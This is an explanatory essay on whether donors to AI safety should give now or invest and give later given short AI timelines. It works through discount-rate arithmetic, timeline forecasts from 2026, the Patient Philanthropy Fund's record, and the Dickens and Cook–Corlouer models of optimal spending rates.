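# When to give to AI safety: donating now or later under short AI timelines

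## The choice between giving now and giving later

A donor who wants to reduce the risks of advanced AI has to decide when to give as well as where. They can give this year, or invest the money and give a larger sum later. A donor who expects steady earnings can also borrow to give more than they own. Philanthropists have long debated timing, usually over horizons of decades. The horizon is shorter for AI because many forecasters now expect transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) within years. Money that arrives after the decisive period may achieve nothing, but a donor who gives early forgoes investment returns and knows less about which work will matter.

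Many of these donors live on ordinary salaries. Some have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities. Others "earn to give", which means they took a well-paid job, often in finance or software, to donate much of the pay. A smaller group, the founders and early employees of successful start-ups, holds most of its wealth in the shares of one company, sometimes an AI company. A pledger may be deciding about a few thousand dollars, and can decide again with next year's salary. A shareholder may be deciding about nearly everything they will ever give, and the share price could halve or triple before they sell.

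Donations to AI safety mainly pay for people. Some do technical research on keeping AI systems under human control, some test new models for dangerous abilities, and others draft and argue for laws or train newcomers to the field. Most work at small nonprofits, which receive the money directly or through a fund whose managers choose the grants.

### The one-year rule

A dollar given next year does more good than a dollar given today when

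(1 + return) × (chance that money can still matter) × (value of a dollar next year ÷ value of a dollar now) > 1

The return is what the donor's investments earn over the year, after tax and fees. The second number is the probability that a donation made a year from now can still affect the outcome. It is below 1 because a catastrophe might happen first or the outcome might already be settled. Donors who doubt they will follow through can include that risk here too. The third number compares how much good an extra dollar would do now and a year from now, assuming money can still affect the outcome then.

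Suppose a donor expects a 20% annual return, sees a 15% chance that money will stop mattering within the year, and thinks a dollar given next year will do 10% less good than one given now. A dollar held for a year would then do 1.20 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.92 times as much good as a dollar given now, so the donor should give now. If the same donor expected a 50% return, the figure would be 1.15 and waiting would be better.

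Multiplying the last two numbers gives 0.765, so delaying a donation by a year reduces its value by 23.5%, before any investment return. This yearly loss is the philanthropic discount rate. Investments have to earn about 31% over the year to make up for it.

Most disagreements about timing are about one of the three numbers. Donors who hold AI stocks, some of them with borrowed money, expect returns well above 20%. Their critics answer that a concentrated position can lose most of its value just before the donor needs it. Advocates of patient philanthropy, who would invest for decades before giving, need the second number, the chance that money still matters a year later, to stay very close to 1 every year. At 0.85 a year, the chance that money still matters after 20 years is about 4%.

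People disagree about whether money will still matter once AI has overtaken humans. ScienceMon (2025), a biologist and Giving What We Can pledger, argued in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* that donors should give quickly if superintelligence is coming soon. If it goes badly, nobody will be left to help in 2040, and if it goes well, nobody will need much help. ScienceMon had global health in mind, but the argument applies to any cause. Caleb Maresca replied that AI might instead make human labour nearly worthless and capital more valuable, leaving billions of people in need and savers with more to give them. Tristan Cook thought capital was more likely to become useless, because human disempowerment or extinction seemed the most probable outcome and even the good futures looked strange. Jackson Wagner pointed to a transition period when ordinary people can still influence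 events and can see better what needs doing, though by then everyone else will have noticed too. Maresca's scenario is a reason to save for poverty relief or animal welfare, but a much weaker reason to save for AI safety, because most safety work has to happen before the systems in question exist.

The third number is harder to estimate than the other two. It falls below 1 if the field's funding grows, because each further dollar spent in the same period does less good than the one before. Large donations expected from owners of AI company shares would increase next year's funding. The number also falls if later researchers can build on early research. It rises if donors learn which projects work, or if AI makes research cheaper. Some donors expect it to rise very sharply during what they call crunch time, the months or few years just before and during an intelligence explosion, when AI does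 AI research and progress becomes very fast.

In a column carried by the Taipei Times, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that philanthropists should leave a problem for later if it costs $10 billion to fix today but AI will let people fix it for $5 billion in ten years. Irreversible harm, such as lead poisoning in children, becomes more urgent as the future gets brighter. The saving in Cowen's example would add about 7% a year to the third number, less than an ordinary disagreement over timelines would subtract from the second. AI safety includes both kinds of work, because a literature review will be cheaper next year but a missed chance to shape a law may not come back.

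Diminishing returns affect large donors more than small ones. A foundation that spends hundreds of millions of dollars in one year lowers the value of its next dollar, so it has reason to spread its grants over time. A person with $10,000 gives too little to have this effect. Under the rule, that person should give either all of it now or none of it now, and the third number depends almost entirely on what other funders do.

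The rule can mislead a donor who looks only one year ahead. Suppose the product is 0.92 for the coming year, so the donor gives now, but the value of a dollar will double in the year after. The second year's product is 1.20 × 0.85 × 2.00 = 2.04, so waiting both years would have multiplied the good done by 1.87.

Multiplying averages can mislead as well. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, AI moves fast, the donor's stocks gain 80% and a dollar does 1.2 times as much good as today. In the other, the stocks lose 40% and a dollar does 0.6 times as much good. The average return is still 20% and the average value still 0.90. But the stocks gain in the world where money is most useful, so multiplying within each world before averaging gives 1.07, while multiplying the averages gives 0.92, both with the same 0.85 chance that money matters. Mission hedging uses this effect by holding assets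 that gain most in the worlds where a donated dollar does the most good.

### AI timelines in late 2026

The second number depends heavily on AI timelines, or forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. These forecasts shifted abruptly in the autumn of 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027, at which point a company would rather fire all its human researchers than go without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

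Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The group's methods give dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive modelled forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. Since the forecast moved that far because of one report, it could presumably move back. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

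Other forecasters expect a longer wait. On Metaculus, which pools its users' predictions, the median date for the first general AI system stood at November 2030 in mid-2026, before METR's estimate, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The slowest of the well-known forecasts is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports an April and May survey of AI scientists, economists and other specialists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, was 2047.

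Different definitions explain part of the gap. A superhuman AI researcher needs to excel at only one job, while the panel's AGI must outperform nearly all professionals in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most of the panellists must also agree that the AGI exists.

The record of AI forecasts is a reason to move the panel's 2050 median earlier, but not to discard it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, though AI experts underestimated it too. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though the result still awaited formal validation when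 Todd wrote in October, and by then AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In the panel's own survey, experts expected AI to handle software tasks of about 3.4 hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. But Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far, and the panel's definition of AGI is closer to those measures than to mathematics.

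Since 2022, forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have mostly moved earlier, and by a large amount. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a comparison of forecasts from that period, lists a Metaculus median of 2040 for general AI as of October 2022. In less than four years, that median moved about ten years earlier. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had also moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 by October 2022. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

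### Why a median is not enough

Two donors with the same median estimate for when transformative AI will arrive can still reach opposite answers. Suppose both put the median at the end of 2030, and both think money stops mattering once it arrives. One gives a 25% chance to arrival in 2027, which leaves a 75% chance that money still matters after that year. With the return and the value of a dollar from the earlier example, the product is 1.20 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.81, so this donor should give now. The other puts the chance of arrival in 2027 at 2% and gets 1.06, so that donor should wait a year and then recalculate.

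The same arithmetic gives the return an investor would need under published forecasts. The figures below assume that money stops mattering when the forecast milestone arrives and that a dollar loses a tenth of its value over the year. The figures for Metaculus and the expert panel also assume that the risk is spread evenly over the years before the forecast date.

| Forecast | Chance that money still matters after about a year | Return needed to justify waiting |
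|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, all white-collar work | 35% to 65% | 71% to 217% |
| Metaculus, general AI | 85% | 31% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | 98% | 13% |

An ordinary stock portfolio might return 13% in a good year, but almost nothing reliably earns 71%. The assumption behind the table is crude, because none of these forecasts gives the date a donor most needs. Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of a given capability from the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Donations to AI safety stop being useful at that point, which could come before AI has automated all office work or some years after.

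People also confuse the most likely year in a forecast with the median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, their single most likely year, and later added a note explaining that their medians were later. A long tail of late dates makes the median later than the most likely year. Even people who expect fast progress can put substantial probability on late dates. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Brendan Halstead gave full automation of coding a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, which left a 20% chance for later dates.

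Mowshowitz concludes that a good plan must work if the crucial events come in 2027 and include a fallback if they do not. This favors the field as a whole spending quickly while keeping some money in reserve. An individual donor doesn't need to split their money the same way. If other funders already hold large reserves, those provide the fallback, and a small donor adds more by funding work in the early years. It may be useful for a few donors to save if everyone else is spending as much as they can.

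### Setting aside, granting and spending

"Giving now" can mean setting money aside for charity, granting it to an organisation, or having the organisation spend it. These steps can be years apart, and the reasons for hurrying one may not apply to the others.

A donor-advised fund lets a donor take a tax deduction now and recommend grants later. The donor irrevocably gives cash or shares to the charity that runs the account, and the balance stays invested until it is granted. Someone with an unusually high income this year may benefit considerably from deducting now, even if the one-year rule favours granting later. The account also protects the money if the donor later becomes less willing to give, but the donor cannot take it back in an emergency or grant it to a political campaign.

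A grant may then sit in the recipient's bank account. A charity with 18 months of expenses in reserve may not spend a gift from December 2026 until the middle of 2028. Meanwhile, the money usually earns savings interest instead of a stock market return. At 4% interest, the earlier example gives 1.04 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.80 for each year of delay, which is worse than the 0.92 from keeping the money invested.

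Sometimes a grant helps a charity before the charity spends it. A charity with two years of funding in hand can offer permanent jobs, and good candidates will leave secure posts for them. The donor can ask the charity what it would do differently this quarter if the money came now.

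## The patient philanthropy fund: investing for decades before giving

Advocates of patient philanthropy would invest money for decades or even centuries before giving it away. Their best-known fund is the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which opened in October 2021 at Founders Pledge, a London charity that helps start-up founders donate part of their wealth. According to *Introducing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, the managers keep donors' money in shares until "an extraordinary time, need or opportunity arises". Out-of-control AI is among the dangers they have in mind.

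The idea dates back at least to Benjamin Franklin, who left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to be invested for 200 years. According to Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020), Boston received $5 million in 1990 and Philadelphia $2.3 million. The difference suggests that results depend a good deal on who manages the money.

Among recent writers, the economist Robin Hanson argued early and persistently for saving to give later, and Paul Christiano, now better known for AI safety research, weighed giving now against giving later on a blog in 2013. Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, then developed the argument into a formal theory. Trammell's work prompted *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge* (2020), a proposal to invest members' donations "potentially over centuries or millennia" and to make a grant only when there was a strong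 case that granting the money was better than keeping it invested.

### Other people's impatience

Most people prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later, and governments judge public projects using discount rates that favour the present. This preference raises the return on investments, because people who would rather spend today need a reward for saving. A donor who cares equally about people living now and people living in 2100 can earn that reward without minding the wait.

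Economists describe the relationship with the Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published the underlying model in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly return on investments after inflation, and g is the yearly growth in consumption, meaning what people spend on themselves. The symbol η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much for someone who consumes twice as much. The symbol δ (delta) is the yearly rate at which people discount a benefit merely because it comes later. If r were higher than the right-hand side, people would gain by saving more, and their extra saving would tend to make the two sides equal again.

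Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year, η is 1.5 and most people discount the future at a rate (δ) of 2%. The return is then 2% + 1.5 × 2% = 5%. Suppose also that a donor uses a δ of only 0.1%, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. If this donor waits a year, the money grows by 5% but loses about 3% of its usefulness because the people it would help have become richer, and another 0.1% for the risk of extinction. Waiting therefore gains about 1.9% a year, the difference between other people's δ and the donor's. Waiting a century multiplies the good done by about 6.6.

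The choice of δ matters a great deal. In their studies of climate change, the economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% and William Nordhaus used 3%. A donor who agreed with Nordhaus would lose by waiting in this example. Trammell acknowledged this dependence in a comment under *Phil Trammell: the case for ignoring the world's current problems*, writing that patient philanthropy is a bad idea if ethics turns out to include a preference for the present.

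Yarrow Bouchard objects to overriding that preference on other people's behalf. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (2025), Bouchard imagines giving $10 billion to poor people through GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash. If the recipients put it all in a global index fund earning 7% a year, they would own $8.68 trillion by 2126. They would be free to do this, but few would, so a donor who saves for a century before helping the poor makes a choice the poor themselves would reject. This is a strong objection to saving for cash transfers, but it applies less well to AI safety, where the beneficiaries include people not yet born, who cannot choose between money now and money later.

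### Saving while others spend

The Ramsey example leaves out other funders of the same cause. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) pointed out that a patient donor must also consider how their spending schedule changes everyone else's. Trammell's later paper, *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), models this as a game. Each funder has a fixed budget for one public good, something that benefits everybody whether or not they pay for it, such as a lower risk of catastrophe. The funders differ only in how heavily they discount the future, and at every moment each decides how much to spend and how much to keep invested. Spending has diminishing returns at any given moment.

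The impatient funder spends heavily at the start, and its assets shrink. The patient funder thinks this leaves too much money in the early years and too little in the later ones. Because a dollar does more good when money is scarce, the patient funder gives nothing at first and lets its investments compound. In the simplest versions of the game, the impatient funder provides all the funding until a certain date, and the patient funder provides all of it afterward.

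This arrangement suits the impatient funder, who can spend even faster knowing that someone else will cover the later years. Trammell calls this a first-mover advantage. Both funders could do better by agreeing on a schedule. When they can respond to each other over time, some possible outcomes are as good as what they would get from an agreement.

Patience is worth most to small donors. As a patient donor's share of total funding approaches zero, the share of their budget they would give up to avoid spending on the impatient schedule approaches 100%. In the same forum comment, Trammell guessed that a perfectly patient donor who shares a narrow cause with one equally rich, typically impatient funder should start spending after about 50 years. For a donor who wants to raise human consumption in general, the wait might be 1,000 years. Trammell added that such a fund would probably not survive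 that long, but waiting would still be the best policy on average.

A simplified case gives a small donor a usable test. Suppose the other funders grant a fixed share of their assets each year, receive no new money and earn the same return r as the donor. Call the share they grant s. Their assets, and therefore their grants, grow at r − s a year. If η is 1, the donor's yearly gain from waiting is

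r − (r − s) − δ = s − δ

The return doesn't affect the choice because the other funders earn it too. The small donor should save if the others grant a larger share of their assets each year than the donor's δ, and give if they grant less. If the others grant 7% a year and δ is 0.1%, a donation does 6.9% more good for each year the donor waits, so a dollar invested now and given after 50 years does about 28 times as much good as a dollar given now.

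### The ninefold estimate

Before it opened the fund, Founders Pledge studied a shorter wait in a 2020 report. The report uses the example of Mary, a hypothetical member with $1 million who wants to do as much good as possible over the long term. She can give the money now, or invest it in a stock index fund and give it in ten years. The model multiplies three factors: the investment return, the chance that the money will still go to excellent projects, and the cost-effectiveness of the best projects in ten years compared with today's.

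Founders Pledge estimated a 70% chance that Mary would do more good by waiting, and that she would do nine times as much good on average. The 90% range was from a tenth as much to almost 40 times as much. The 70% is mostly due to her money growing, since it typically doubles over the decade before inflation. The average of nine comes mainly from a minority of cases in which researchers discover far better things to fund. Many of the experts consulted saw a meaningful chance that ten years of such discoveries would make the best projects more than ten times as cost-effective.

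The estimates are lower for causes where researchers have less left to learn. For helping people alive today, Founders Pledge put the average gain from waiting at 2.1 and the chance that waiting is better at 50%. For reducing animal suffering, the figures were 4.2 and 60%.

A donor to AI safety has reason to be wary of the ninefold figure. If the chance that money still matters falls by 15% a year, it is about 20% after ten years. A fund that had doubled by then would do 0.4 times as much expected good as a gift today. To break even, the donor would have to expect the best projects of 2036 to be about two and a half times as cost-effective as those of 2026. With the full ninefold estimate, waiting would do 1.8 times as much expected good as giving today, so a donor who accepts the experts' optimism about learning could still favour waiting. But the experts gave their views in 2020, when the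 field was much newer, and some of the learning they predicted has presumably happened since.

The model also leaves out grants that work like investments because they bring more money or people to the cause later. Founders Pledge thought the returns on these grants could match or beat those of financial investments. Grants to train new safety researchers are an example.

Founders Pledge called the strategy promising and recommended that members consider it for part of their giving, but it did not conclude that waiting is better. One of its reasons, which does not depend on the ninefold figure, is that donors who keep money invested can still fund a rare opportunity when it appears. A fund of limited size could provide most of this benefit, so each additional dollar in reserve adds less.

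### What a saved dollar can lose

Under the Ramsey rule, the philanthropic discount rate is δ + ηg. For a donor with no preference for the present, δ consists of the risks to the money and to the world. The term ηg reflects how giving opportunities worsen as other spending on the cause grows.

Extinction is the danger that economists usually include. Published estimates of the risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe, collected in 2020, averaged 0.23% a year, and the highest was 0.71%. Rates this low hardly affect a fund that earns 5%. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* (March 2020), the interviewers also mentioned the opposite danger, that people may become so rich, or solve so many of their problems, that philanthropy can do little more for them.

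Expropriation means losing the money to a government, a war, a lawsuit or a change in the law. It can happen gradually, through rules that require a fund to pay out its assets. Private foundations in the United States must pay out about 5% of their assets each year, so a foundation that earns 5% after inflation cannot grow. In 2021 two senators proposed payout rules for donor-advised funds too. Trammell calculated that such rules could greatly reduce what a patient donor achieves.

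Value drift is a change in what the donor or the fund's managers want to do with the money. An individual may marry, lose interest or decide to buy a house. A foundation's later trustees may prefer other causes. Founders Pledge gave no yearly rate for value drift or expropriation. It judged that the two together mattered least of its three factors, because a fund with a legal duty to give to charity and legal separation from its parent can avoid most of the risk. That may be right over ten years, but small yearly risks compound. If the risk were 1% a year, 90% of the expected value would survive a decade and 37% would survive a century. A legal duty to give to charity would also still allow trustees to give to causes other than AI safety.

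On whether giving opportunities will worsen, most of Founders Pledge's experts expected learning to outweigh the growth in funding. Nobody has a good way to check this for AI safety. *A simple case for patient philanthropy*, which favours waiting in general, concedes that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

### When the horizon shrinks to years

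Short AI timelines increase δ far more than anything on this list. The gain from patience in the Ramsey example was 1.9% a year, so a 2% yearly chance that money stops mattering is enough to cancel it. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implies a yearly chance of roughly 2%, and the Metaculus forecast implies about 15%. At 15% a year, a fund designed to wait 50 years has about a 0.03% chance of still being useful when it starts to spend.

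Under short timelines, the decision depends even more on what other funders do. With a δ of 15%, saving passes the small donor's test only if the other funders grant more than 15% of their assets a year. If they grant 7%, waiting loses about 8% a year. New donors make waiting even worse, because their money makes later grants larger than those used in the test.

Trammell's argument for patient giving assumes that other donors spend too soon, which may be false in AI safety. Much of the field's money belongs to a few very rich people and their foundations, who share the patient donor's concern for the future and may be holding most of their wealth for later. If they grant 5% of it a year when the danger justifies 15%, the early years are underfunded, and a small donor should fill that gap and leave the later years to them. Under these conditions, Trammell's model, which otherwise implied giving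 nothing for 50 years, implies that a patient donor should give everything at once.

A large saver who sees small donors funding a project may give it less and save the difference, so that some of the small donors' money in effect ends up in the saver's portfolio. Small donors can limit this by choosing projects that large savers would not support.

Even people who give great weight to the distant future disagree about whether the patient argument applies to them. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* recommends spending over saving, with little confidence, both to those who think the decisive period is near and to those who think it is far off. It is slightly more favorable to saving for those who think the period is near, the reverse of what one might expect. A donor who expects a crisis in five years may have good reason to keep money ready for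 it, but that is a separate proposal from investing for decades. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* treats the case for such short-term saving as much weaker for small donors.

### Saving for the slow futures

Supporters of patient philanthropy reply that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so donors should set some money aside in case it takes decades. Founders Pledge's *How the Patient Philanthropy and Global Catastrophic Risks Funds work together* compares the patient fund with a sister fund that makes grants continuously. It acknowledges that donors may prefer the sister fund if they expect the main threats soon and think people can reduce them now, but it suggests that many donors should split their money between the two.

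It describes two imaginary founders who both worry about AI. Alex thinks that transformative AI could come soon, using much the same methods as current systems, and that existing safety research is promising, so Alex puts 80% into the sister fund and 20% into the patient fund. Bo expects powerful AI to work quite differently, which would make current safety research much less useful, and to arrive suddenly, when a great deal of money might be needed at once. Bo therefore reverses the percentages. Bo's belief that powerful AI will work differently has become harder to hold, because the systems behind the 2026 forecasts were developed from the machine learning models that Bo expected to be superseded.

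Uncertainty about timelines strengthens the case for waiting by more than an average forecast suggests. Suppose a donor puts an 80% chance on a fast world, where money has a 20% chance of ceasing to matter each year, and a 20% chance on a slow world, where that yearly chance is 0.2%. The weighted average is 16% a year, which implies only a 0.5% chance that money still matters after 30 years. The correct figure is 19%, almost all of it from the slow world.

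That is still not enough to justify a 30-year wait. In the Ramsey example, money gained about 2% a year before any allowance for the risk of extinction. At that rate, a gift after 30 years would do about a third as much good as a gift now, and a gift after 100 years would do 1.2 times as much. But a 1% yearly risk of expropriation or value drift reduces the 100-year figure to 0.4. The argument for saving in case timelines are slow therefore needs an institution that can protect its money and keep to its purpose for a century, which few institutions have done.

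Splitting is also hard to justify for small donors, because their gifts don't run into diminishing returns. Founders Pledge admits that a donor who thinks one fund has even 2% more expected impact should logically give it everything. It still defends splitting, arguing that such estimates are too uncertain to rely on and that a donor may find two quite different views of the world plausible. Many donors will also have future income to give from if AI develops slowly. A 30-year-old who gives a tenth of their salary will still be earning in 2050 if AI takes that long, and can give then without saving anything now.

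### The fund from 2021 to 2026

The fund started with $1 million from backers including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The money goes into a low-cost global stock index fund. Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024) describes the fund as a special trust inside the charity, which is its only trustee and leaves the management to a committee. Trammell is one of the committee's five members. Founders Pledge pays the running costs, so each donation can be invested in full.

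In late 2026, Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page listed $3,249,320 invested. The figure had not changed since at least August 2025, so the real balance is probably somewhat different. Founders Pledge granted £148.9 million in 2024, about 60 times the size of the fund. Its members have had five years to take up patient philanthropy but have mostly given elsewhere. Giving What We Can no longer recommends the fund.

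The committee makes one small grant a year, worth less than 1% of the fund, to stay in practice. In 2022 it paid $2,000 for an analysis of nuclear security funding, as Founders Pledge described in *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security*. It gave $2,000 in 2023 for work on existential risk and $2,600 in 2024 for British policy on AI and biotechnology. The largest grant, $5,393, went to METR in September 2025 for measuring what AI systems can do on their own, a year before METR's estimate of faster progress. The four grants total about $12,000.

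The fund's rules allow it to spend everything if the decisive moment comes. The committee has made no large grant for AI, although one of its grantees has provided some of the best evidence that the moment may be close. Giving $3 million to AI safety would help the field modestly, but it would end the fund's experiment with investing for decades before giving.

*Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* (2021) set two targets. At $10 million the fund can start considering private investments, and at $100 million it will become an independent charity. It can also become independent after ten years, in October 2031, if it has reached $10 million by then. Reaching that amount in time would take growth of more than 20% a year from returns and new donations combined. With no new donations and a 7% annual return, the fund would reach $10 million in about 2042.

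## Two models of how fast AI safety funders should spend

Funders who decide against waiting decades still have to choose how fast to spend. If they spend everything this year, they will use up the best projects and have nothing left for later ones. If they spend 3% a year, most of the money may be unused when transformative AI arrives. Two models, from 2021 and 2022, calculate the best rate. Both treat all the money for AI safety as one fund with one manager, and both use a forecast of when AGI will arrive. The best rate is at most 5% a year in Michael Dickens's model and up to 35% in Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer's. These figures are out of date because forecasts at the time put AGI around 2040 or 2050, but donors still have to judge the assumptions behind them.

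### Dickens's model by decades

Dickens, who writes about investing and charitable giving, began with simpler models in *Giving now vs. later for existential risk* (2020). None of them strongly favoured giving now or waiting. Waiting looked better if nobody else was funding the cause and the movement was not growing. Faster growth, or more spending by others, favoured giving now.

A year later, Dickens (2021) built a model around AI timelines in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* Once a decade, for two centuries, the fund's manager decides how much to spend on safety research and keeps the rest invested. If the fund has paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, the AGI is friendly and humanity survives. Otherwise everyone dies. The manager doesn't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is enough, so the model gives each a log-normal distribution, a lopsided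 bell curve with a long tail of high values. For example, a manager whose median estimate for AGI's arrival is 30 years away can still think 300 years is plausible.

If K is the fund's capital, s the share spent this decade and r the yearly return, then

capital next decade = K × (1 − s) × (1 + r)^10

With a 7% return, a fund that spends 30% of its capital in a decade still ends the decade 38% larger. The manager chooses the share for each decade to maximise the sum, over all decades, of

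(chance that AGI arrives in that decade) × (chance that the research so far is enough) × log(remaining capital)

Dickens used the logarithm on the assumption that if humanity survived, it could spend the leftover money on other good things, and that each doubling of that money would add the same amount of value. The model has six inputs: the starting capital, the investment return, and a median and a spread for both the cost of enough research and the arrival date.

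| Median date of AGI | Recommended spending |
|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% a year in the first decade, then 1% to 2% |
| Around 2050 | About 3% a year at the peak |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

When AGI is very unlikely in the current decade, the manager spends nothing and invests. Spending rises within a few decades of the median date for AGI and falls afterward if AGI still hasn't arrived, because under a log-normal distribution, a long wait suggests that the remaining wait will also be long. Dickens called this a toy model and concluded from it only that shorter timelines call for faster spending. Dickens did not trust intuition on a question involving compound growth, even though this conclusion had seemed obvious.

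### The value of leftover money

The low rates depend heavily on the logarithm. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave leftover money no value and minimised the chance of extinction. The fund still spent faster when timelines were shorter, but it spent a much larger share each decade. When timelines were short and returns low, it spent a little at a time and then everything left at once, usually in or shortly before the decade when AGI was most dangerous.

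William Kiely argued in the comments that the earlier draft was the better model. If a friendly AGI can prevent all later catastrophes, then survival brings an enormous future, and the donors' remaining money adds little to it. Kiely suggested separating the money for AI safety from the money for other causes. Dickens replied that it was unclear what the world would be like after AGI. Dickens also thought the result was stronger if the fund had a reason to save, because a fund that can buy only safety research will obviously spend a lot on it.

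That strongly supports the conclusion that timelines matter, but it does little to justify the 3% and 5% figures. A donor who has already set money aside for AI safety has in effect followed Kiely's advice about separate pots, and the earlier draft fits that donor better.

The figures also depend on the unit used to count the money. Extinction scores zero, and survival scores the logarithm of the remaining capital. Suppose a manager considers spending half of a $10 billion fund on research. If the money is counted in dollars, the logarithm falls from 23.0 to 22.3, so the spending is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival from 50% to just 51.6%. In billions of dollars, the logarithm falls from 2.3 to 1.6, and the chance of survival would have to rise from 50% to 71.5%. Choosing a unit therefore means judging how much worse extinction is than surviving with less money, and the list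 of six inputs leaves out this ethical judgement.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, gave leftover money no value. Their funder maximises the probability that AGI goes well and can buy two things. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence is control over how companies develop AGI, whether through personal connections or through laws. The model tracks money (M), research (R) and influence (I) continuously. If x is yearly spending on research and y is yearly spending on influence, then

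change in M = rM − x − y

change in R = x^a × R^b − qR

change in I = c × y^a × I^b − qI

Research and influence each have their own values of a, b and q. The exponent a sets how steeply returns diminish within a year. The exponent b sets whether what the funder already has makes more of it cheaper (above 0) or dearer (below 0). The last term is decay, at a rate of q a year. Cook supplied these guesses:

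| Input | Research | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| a, returns to spending | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| b, effect of the existing stock | 0 | 0.3 |
| q, yearly decay | 3% | 25% |

When a is 0.3, ten times the spending in one year produces only twice as much research. A funder who spends $1 billion in one year therefore gets about as much research as one who spends $100 million a year for two years, which is a strong reason to start early and spread the money out. Influence decays much faster than research, losing half its value in 2.8 years, because the companies a funder has influence over may fall behind others.

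The multiplier c stands for competition. As more people try to influence AI developers, and more companies join the race, each dollar buys less influence. Cook set c at 1 for 2015, 0.9 for 2017 and 0.6 for 2022, and assumed it would eventually fall to 0.02, making influence 50 times as expensive as in 2015.

Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, S:

S = (0.6 × R^ρ + 0.4 × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

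The parameter ρ (rho) measures how well research and influence can replace each other. If it is 1, enough research makes up for having no influence. At lower values, a shortage of either limits preparedness. Cook chose 0.3, on the view that the problem is mainly technical but that nobody can solve it without influencing the developers.

The chance of success, Q, follows an S-shaped curve:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(S − m)))

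Here m is the preparedness at which success is a coin toss, and k sets how steep the curve is. A poorly prepared funder gains little from a bit more work, one near the middle gains a lot, and a very well prepared one gains little again. The funder then chooses x and y at every moment to maximise

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. The discount rate d is 2% a year and covers other catastrophes that would make the work useless. In words, the funder adds up the chance of success at every possible arrival date, weighted by how likely that date is.

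The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook reports having taken at least five minutes over each guess, "sometimes no more". The equations have no exact solution, so a computer searches for good spending schedules and may miss the best one.

### From 5% to 35% a year

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three median dates of AGI and three levels of difficulty. In the easy case, AGI would have had a 25% chance of going well if it had arrived in 2022. The chance was 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The table gives the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets are the relative gains in the probability of success over spending a constant 4% a year.

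| Difficulty | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% to 6.5% (2%) |

A gain of 15% would raise a 28% chance of success to about 32%. In the hard case with a 2050 median, the best schedule barely improves on spending 4% a year, because the funder is on the flat left end of the success curve and can't afford any plan that would move it far from there.

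Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were in fact spending at most 3% a year. They took the $80 million that Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder, had spent on AI risk in 2021, and assumed that at least a sixth of its $17.8 billion was meant for that cause. If only a tenth was meant for AI, the rate was about 4.5%.

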